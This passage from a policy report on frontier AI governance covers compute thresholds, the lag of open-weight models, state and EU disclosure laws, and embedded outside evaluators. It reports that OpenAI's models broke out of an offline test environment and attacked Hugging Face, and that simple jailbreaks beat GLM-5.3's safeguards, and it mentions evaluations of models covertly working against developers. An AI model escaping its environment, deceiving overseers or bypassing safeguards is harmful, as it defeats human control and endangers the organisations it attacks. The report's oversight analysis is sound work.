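| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of estimates, from which the lowest and highest rates are taken. At the lowest rate, after two years a group would still need 10,000 chips running for 32 days, if each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A well-funded start-up could rent that many, but a gang would struggle to. At the highest rate, 64 chips running for less than two weeks would be enough.

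Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the cost of matching an old model by a factor of 3.9 each year, or about 15 over two years.

#### Why the rate is so uncertain

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability score, C. Among models trained in the same way, the score rises with the logarithm of the training compute, F:

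C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. The central estimates, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, give a factor of about 6.

But the estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. A small error in k has a large effect because k is in an exponent.

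*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from developers using more compute each year, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. If so, a small group would gain less from new algorithms than the measured rates imply.

#### Two models on either side of the line

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Six months later the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same on Epoch's capability index (148 against 147) with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about one-86th as much. Epoch calls its Grok figure speculative, but even if it is five times too high, Grok 4 would be at the 10^26 threshold and Kimi K2.5 far below it.

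Better algorithms may explain only part of the difference. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or let a model work longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both as ways to gain capability that a training threshold misses.

According to the same survey, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For Kimi K2.5, 1% is 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 26 days on 64 of the chips in the example above. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $120,000. Compute thresholds therefore do little to reveal groups that modify other people's models, whatever the rate of progress.

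Lowering the compute threshold would cover more of the models that are cheap to train, but it would also add to the regulator's work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that, by the end of 2028, 81 models will exceed the existing threshold of 10^26 FLOP and 165 will exceed the existing threshold of 10^25.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Epoch compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models. It considered the open model caught up if the closed one wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag was six months.

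Mozilla got a similar figure, 4.4 months, from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but there is little sign of this in later figures.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks through most of 2025. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI and Barry used different tests, so the higher estimate may not mean that the gap widened.

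The latest general estimate is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading public models, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

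Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag for Chinese models could reach nine months if American companies' new defences against distillation work. Current estimates support a lag of roughly three to seven months, with no clear trend.

The gap between open and closed models may be larger than public tests show. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to these tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the tests could understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best models private. But a criminal doesn't need the best model to attack a poorly defended hospital.

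The largest open models need a server with several expensive chips. Models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card lag further behind the frontier, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that they match it within a year, which is hardly enough time for legislators to write a law.

### Why companies give models away

Competition leads some companies to hide their methods, but it also leads some to give away the finished model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk of what companies hope to gain from giving models away. IBM sells consulting and software around its open models, Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and Alibaba and Google want to attract customers to their cloud services. China's government also supports open-weight developers, partly through a fund of about $8 billion.

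A company that releases model weights to win users has no reason to ask who those users are, and requiring them to register would drive some to a rival. So the model can spread to thousands of people without the developer knowing who has it.

Competition may also end some of these releases. According to Mozilla, open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3. RedMonk found that companies are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons.

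### What outsiders can inspect

Open weights let outsiders test a model without asking its developer. CAISI, the American testing centre, examined GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release. CAISI, Epoch and Anthropic also examined GLM-5.3 within about six weeks. AISI points out that some safety research requires access to the weights.

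Anthropic researchers got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model, between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that open models are dangerous. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

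The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Outside testing may therefore start only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

Defenders use the same models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so it used a GLM model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that what defenders learn from one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the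 update, which supports Papadatos's point about speed.

Weights also don't reveal how a developer made the model. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. The Swiss consortium shows that a full release is possible, but it had public money and no customers to lose to a rival. Outsiders can learn little about a privately modified copy by testing the public model.

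### Clouds, chips and model hosts

Cloud providers know who pays for their chips, how many each customer uses and for how long. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Banks already do similar identity checks on people who open accounts.

Customer checks would work best for large jobs. A provider would notice an unknown customer who wanted 10,000 chips for a month, but a request for 64 chips for 26 days would look like an ordinary business contract. A gang could also split the work between providers or use a front company. To learn more, the provider would have to inspect what customers run, which would expose honest customers' secrets.

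Governments can track large chip purchases more easily because chip production and computing power are concentrated. Barnett wants governments to preserve this concentration by steering small buyers towards cloud services and requiring new chips to report their location. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the treaty to limit training. His proposals would burden many harmless users, and they wouldn't cover chips that smugglers have already moved or the graphics cards in people's homes.

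Model hosts such as Hugging Face can count downloads, remove a dangerous model and cut off people who run models on their servers. The malware in the Ukrainian case depended on a model running on a host's servers, so the host could in principle have seen and blocked its requests. The host could not have done so if the hackers had run their own copy of the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

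## What do the disclosure laws require, and what have they produced?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU require large AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious accidents to a regulator. So far these laws have led to published safety documents and some requests for information, but no public count of accidents and apparently no fines. This is partly because California's law took effect only in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027, when California's first public reports are also due.

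### Four sets of rules

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.

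| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model operates at least partly in New York | Large frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 FLOP |
| What they publish | A safety framework; a report on each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | A safety framework | A summary of training data; short versions of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risks (Code) |
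| What only the regulator gets | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus registration details | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports; technical documents on request; the full framework and model report (Code) |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) |
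| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Every year | None, but the Code usually expects outside tests of the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

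The dates for the Illinois law come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the law's deadlines and penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly audit as Illinois's main addition to the other states' approach.

Small differences in wording could matter a lot. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by investigating slowly. A developer in California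 can choose its own reasonable schedule for sending summaries of internal risks, but in New York the regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

The American laws mostly make existing industry practices mandatory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that match industry practice became law. A company that already publishes system cards can put the required information in them, so these laws should change less at Anthropic or OpenAI than at developers that used to publish very little.

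### How SB 53 works

California's law requires a large developer to write, publish, and follow its own safety framework, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders were involved.

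The attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test each new model's hacking abilities for a month before release, but it releases a model after a week of testing to beat a rival. It has broken its framework, and if it wrote in the system card that the testing lasted a month, it has also made a false statement. A developer is not liable for a mistaken statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

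The company could avoid the first violation by changing the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. On a literal reading, the company could release the model before telling the public that it had weakened a promise.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises outside its legal compliance framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause development, probably without breaking the law.

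Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. No inspector regularly compares a developer's framework with what the company does. The law does protect employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

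### Which accidents count?

A developer doesn't have to report every serious accident. SB 53 limits "critical safety incidents" to four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour)

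A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York uses the same four definitions.

If spies stole a frontier model's weights, this definition wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. That gap is strange because the authorities would have the best chance of limiting the damage in the first days after the theft.

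The break-ins of 2026 may not count either. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for counting them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attorney general could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls. OpenAI could reply that the models had merely found a hole in the environment, or that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

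In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the Australian agency 29 days after documenting the break-in. If such an incident did count under the laws, a report would have been due within 15 days in California and, had the RAISE Act been in force, within three days in New York. But these reports go to an American state government, and neither law requires the developer to warn the organisation its model broke into.

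Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. The simplest change would be to require developers to report any theft of frontier weights and any unauthorised intrusion by their own models. The state would then receive more reports about minor events and need staff to sort through them.

### What have the laws produced?

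The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported to California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymous totals. The attorney general must publish similar information about whistleblower reports. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028.

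The first California total will be hard to interpret. A zero could mean that developers broke the law by not reporting accidents, or that they had only accidents that didn't meet the definition. The total would be more useful if the office also said how many reports it received that fell outside the definition.

#### An alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, according to Fortune. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but denied breaking the law.

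The watchdog could raise this dispute because the framework was public, which let it compare the developer's promise with its release. But members of the public can't sue under SB 53, and the attorney general has not publicly decided who was right.

#### California and Florida go to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He had already subpoenaed the company for information about its security incidents. OpenAI had told CBS News that it looked forward to explaining what it had done in response (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

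The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. These claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that attorneys general have generally used consumer protection law in cases about intrusions by AI agents.

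General law can also give a state stronger remedies. A court can order a company to end a public nuisance, while SB 53 allows only a fine for breaking its disclosure rules. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would worry a developer far more than a $1 million fine.

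#### Registration in New York

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January, name their main owners and give the state three contacts. The state will publish a list of registered developers, which may be the law's first public output.

Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer that doesn't register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The act also bars it from developing or operating a frontier model in the state. A spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state would enforce the ban, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

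New York has done more than California to pay for supervision. Registered developers share the cost of the office that administers the law. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review safety frameworks and will test AI systems independently. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, though according to Legal 500 she was still hiring its lawyers.

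The office can also write regulations, and may consider requiring more information, such as what a developer learned after an incident. California would generally need a new law to require more. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, but only legislators can adopt them.

#### The EU's first requests

The EU's disclosure duties have been in force the longest, and its August 2026 requests for information are the clearest evidence so far about compliance. The EU asked more than 30 companies about missing training-data summaries a year after the duty to publish them began, so the legal duty alone didn't make every company disclose. How many of those companies now publish will indicate whether the threat of a fine works better. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine against a model developer by early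 December.

### Is a $1 million fine enough?

According to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July. The table compares the maximum penalties with that figure.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of $65 billion | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
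| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 0.0046% | 24 minutes |
| EU maximum | $1.95 billion | 3% | 11 days |

A run rate is an unaudited figure that projects a recent period's revenue over a whole year. The EU would base the maximum fine on the previous financial year's turnover, which is lower for a fast-growing company. If that turnover were $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million.

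A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If the chance of paying is 50%, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000. A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day. If skipping a promised test let it launch a model a day earlier and take in 1% more that day, it would gain about $1.8 million.

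SB 53 caps penalties per violation but doesn't define how to count violations. If a company broke a promise 50 times and a court counted each breach separately, the maximum would be $50 million, less than seven hours of the company's revenue. California would need to prove 1,950 separate violations to match the EU maximum in this example.

The fine is therefore too small to deter a large developer. But if a court found that a company had lied about safety, the company could lose customers and government contracts, or its investors could sue. SB 53 may deter violations mainly by making such a finding possible. This deterrent works only if the attorney general is willing to bring a case for a small fine.

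### Trade secrets

A law that forces a company to publish its methods could strengthen its rivals and reduce its reason to invest in new methods. The American laws mostly avoid this. They don't require developers to publish their training compute, data or model architecture, which competition gives them the most reason to hide. They also let developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger their security or the public's.

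A company could use redaction to hide an embarrassing result. California and New York require companies to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. Neither law requires them to send the original to the regulator, so an official who doubts a company's explanation may need to start an investigation to see the unredacted version.

The objection is stronger against laws on training data. A separate California law requires developers to publish information about the data they train on. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that this law takes its trade secrets without compensation and violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's data mix could be valuable to a rival, but a general list of sources reveals much less than a training recipe.

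### Compelled speech

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1985, courts have generally let governments require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about a product, provided the burden isn't excessive. A court would have to decide whether a safety framework or risk assessment is that kind of information.

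Two 2024 decisions give developers an argument that it isn't. The federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that websites assess how their designs might expose children to harmful content. The court treated both as forcing companies to give opinions on contested subjects. A developer could say the same about having to estimate the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. Sending the estimate privately to a regulator might not solve the problem, because the court blocked the reports on children even though companies had to give them to the state only on request.

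California could reply that those laws concerned companies' judgments about other people's speech, while SB 53 concerns the dangers of the company's own product. It could add that a developer writes its own framework and doesn't have to adopt the state's view of the risks. This reply is strong for facts such as test results, dates and whether a company followed its procedures, but weaker for an overall judgment about catastrophic risk.

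The federal government may press this objection. Its task force is supposed to challenge state AI laws on First Amendment and interstate commerce grounds, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*.

The commerce argument is that one state shouldn't regulate the whole country. *Beyond the Border* (Frazier, 2025) calls laws that reach beyond a state's borders costly and constitutionally questionable. SB 53 has no express geographic limit, so it is more exposed to this argument than the RAISE Act. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states, so an effect outside the state isn't enough to strike down a law.

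### Cost

These laws probably cost a large developer little compared with its revenue. Suppose it needed ten more people, at $500,000 a year each, to write frameworks, assess risks and file reports. That $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company just past the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% for one with $65 billion. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, supports SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of imposing technical rules and prior approval, because disclosure leaves room for experiments.

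The three states' rules are similar, so complying with all of them costs less than it would if they differed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they already form a national standard in practice. A developer could prepare every incident report within 72 hours and use the same framework in all three states, provided the framework was detailed enough for New York. It would still have to deal with several agencies, and the Illinois audits will add to its costs.

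Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) report in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released new models late in those markets, or not at all. Disclosure duties may have contributed to these delays, which can cost companies more than the paperwork does. But companies also have to consider privacy and competition law, so a delay in Europe doesn't prove that the AI Act caused it.

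### Promises too vague to break

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 acknowledges that the bill set no particular standards for disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. This lets the rules adapt to new technology but also gives companies a reason to promise little.

If one company promises two months of outside testing, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both release a model after two weeks, only the first has clearly broken its framework, because the second can say that two weeks was appropriate. The law could therefore punish the company that made the more useful promise and encourage other companies to avoid giving numbers.

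The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that this worry is realistic, since OpenAI's defence relied on an ambiguity in its document. However, a framework must cover all ten subjects, and a regulator could argue that a few empty sentences don't describe a company's approach to them. New York's requirement for detail makes that argument easier. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the required level of detail as one of the main choices California still has to make. Without a minimum standard, an honest auditor in Illinois might find that a company had fully followed its framework but learn almost nothing about whether its models were safe.

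### Does a common duty make candour less costly?

Requiring all developers to disclose removes some of the competitive disadvantage of being candid. If only one developer discloses that its model helps amateurs plan cyberattacks, customers may wrongly conclude that rival models are safer. Requiring every developer to publish results from the same test lets customers compare models, so the candid company no longer looks unusually dangerous. SB 53 achieves this only partly, because companies choose their own tests and can describe the results differently.

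Under the duty, developers still lose something when they give away a useful method. Suppose two equal developers each lose 10 when the other learns their methods and gain 10 from learning the other's. A duty on both leaves neither worse off overall. But if one is ahead, it might lose 30 and gain only 10. The leader would still oppose the law, and would have less reason to develop methods that it had to share. This is a good argument for leaving training methods out, as the American laws do.

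A disclosure duty that applies to every developer can also increase their legal risk, because each must produce documents that might be used against it in court. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in August and called the attack a "warning shot". California sued over it less than three months later. Bonta may have had a strong case even without the report, but other developers could still conclude that a shorter report would have been safer. Confidential incident reports reduce this risk only a little, because California's attorney general can receive them too.

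There isn't yet a good measure of whether these laws have made companies more open. The latest scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index describe models from before SB 53 existed. Comparing system cards from 2025 and 2026 would help, particularly for developers that used to publish the least. The comparison would need to account for the accidents of 2026, which gave companies other reasons to say more about safety.

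### Developers outside the laws' reach

A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and still escape most of SB 53 if its revenue was below $500 million. It wouldn't need a safety framework. When it released a model, its report would only have to include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. If it never released the model, it wouldn't have to publish a report.

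Such a company would still have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act for breaking these duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, so a state would have to rely on other laws to punish a smaller one.

The frontier duties don't apply to models trained with less compute than the thresholds. Kimi K2.5, for example, probably falls below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, but the American states can't under their present definitions. The laws cover foreign developers above the thresholds if they operate in New York or sell in the EU, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets there.

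Developers can also refuse to sign the EU's voluntary Code, as Meta did in 2025. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must show its compliance in its own way, which makes its practices harder to compare with those of companies that signed.

Congress could bring more developers under one set of rules, or remove some of the duties they already have. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed as of July 2026, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

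## Can outside evaluators see what the public cannot?

Since October 2026, a few outside evaluators have been embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI, where they examine material that the companies keep from everyone else. But the companies choose these evaluators and can remove evidence from their reports, so the public may get a conclusion without most of the facts behind it.

### What the public gains from a trusted outsider

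A developer can let an evaluator check documents that it doesn't want rivals to read, and the evaluator then publishes only a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company accepts this arrangement because some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

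If outside evaluation works, it reduces the cost of disclosure. In the disclosure-cost model, cutting that cost from 30 to 10 reduces the share of companies that disclose nothing from 60% to 20%.

How much the public gains depends on how often evaluators catch false claims. Suppose 80% of companies' safety claims are true, and evaluators never reject a true one. If they catch 90% of the false claims, about 98% of the claims they approve are true. If poor access means they catch only 40%, the figure is about 87%. If they approve everything, the figure stays at 80%, but their approval may still make people more confident in the claims.

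Secrecy can also protect the evaluator, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement that avoids this problem, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### From informal tests to the September pledges

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used to work with developers informally. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had tried out evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but they had not formally committed to giving it access.

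Companies still controlled much of the evaluation process in 2026. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that the UK government's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version.

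Evaluators sometimes published unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automating its research were low and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One criticism was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

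The summer's accidents led to larger promises. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Amodei's pledge (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Altman said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Competition seems to have encouraged openness in this case, since OpenAI would have looked bad if only Anthropic had made the promise.

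On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep its promise with a very limited review.

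#### The argument over publication

The companies were less generous in private negotiations. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. They worried that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take information to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

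Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was seeking only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over full reports. The news agency's sources were anonymous, but it had also seen a contract that let a company block publication of confidential information.

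### How do the two companies' terms compare?

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November. Anthropic has three levels of access. At the lowest level, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which adds access similar to an employee's, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

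OpenAI made separate agreements with four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two outside evaluators at OpenAI. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press reports of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
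|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected records |
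| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything it considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or intellectual property | Anything it hasn't approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, with limits on what employees tell it | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
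| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions have affected their work. This right is valuable because readers can't account for missing evidence if they don't know it is missing.

OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, have different aims. METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself called the scope less expansive than METR's proposal. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports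 that Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This seems more like consulting than evaluation, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, at least with Transluce. But the company has let outsiders examine unreleased models when no law required it to, and has agreed to plan a broader assessment with Transluce for early 2027.

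#### What evaluators can't publish

The restriction on internal-only models matters because the public knows least about them. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but failed on an internal one, it couldn't publish the second result. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. The directors could act on those findings, but the public would have to trust that they had.

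The rules also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff skipped a safety check, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents an evaluator from publishing office rumours as fact. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes let Apollo say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

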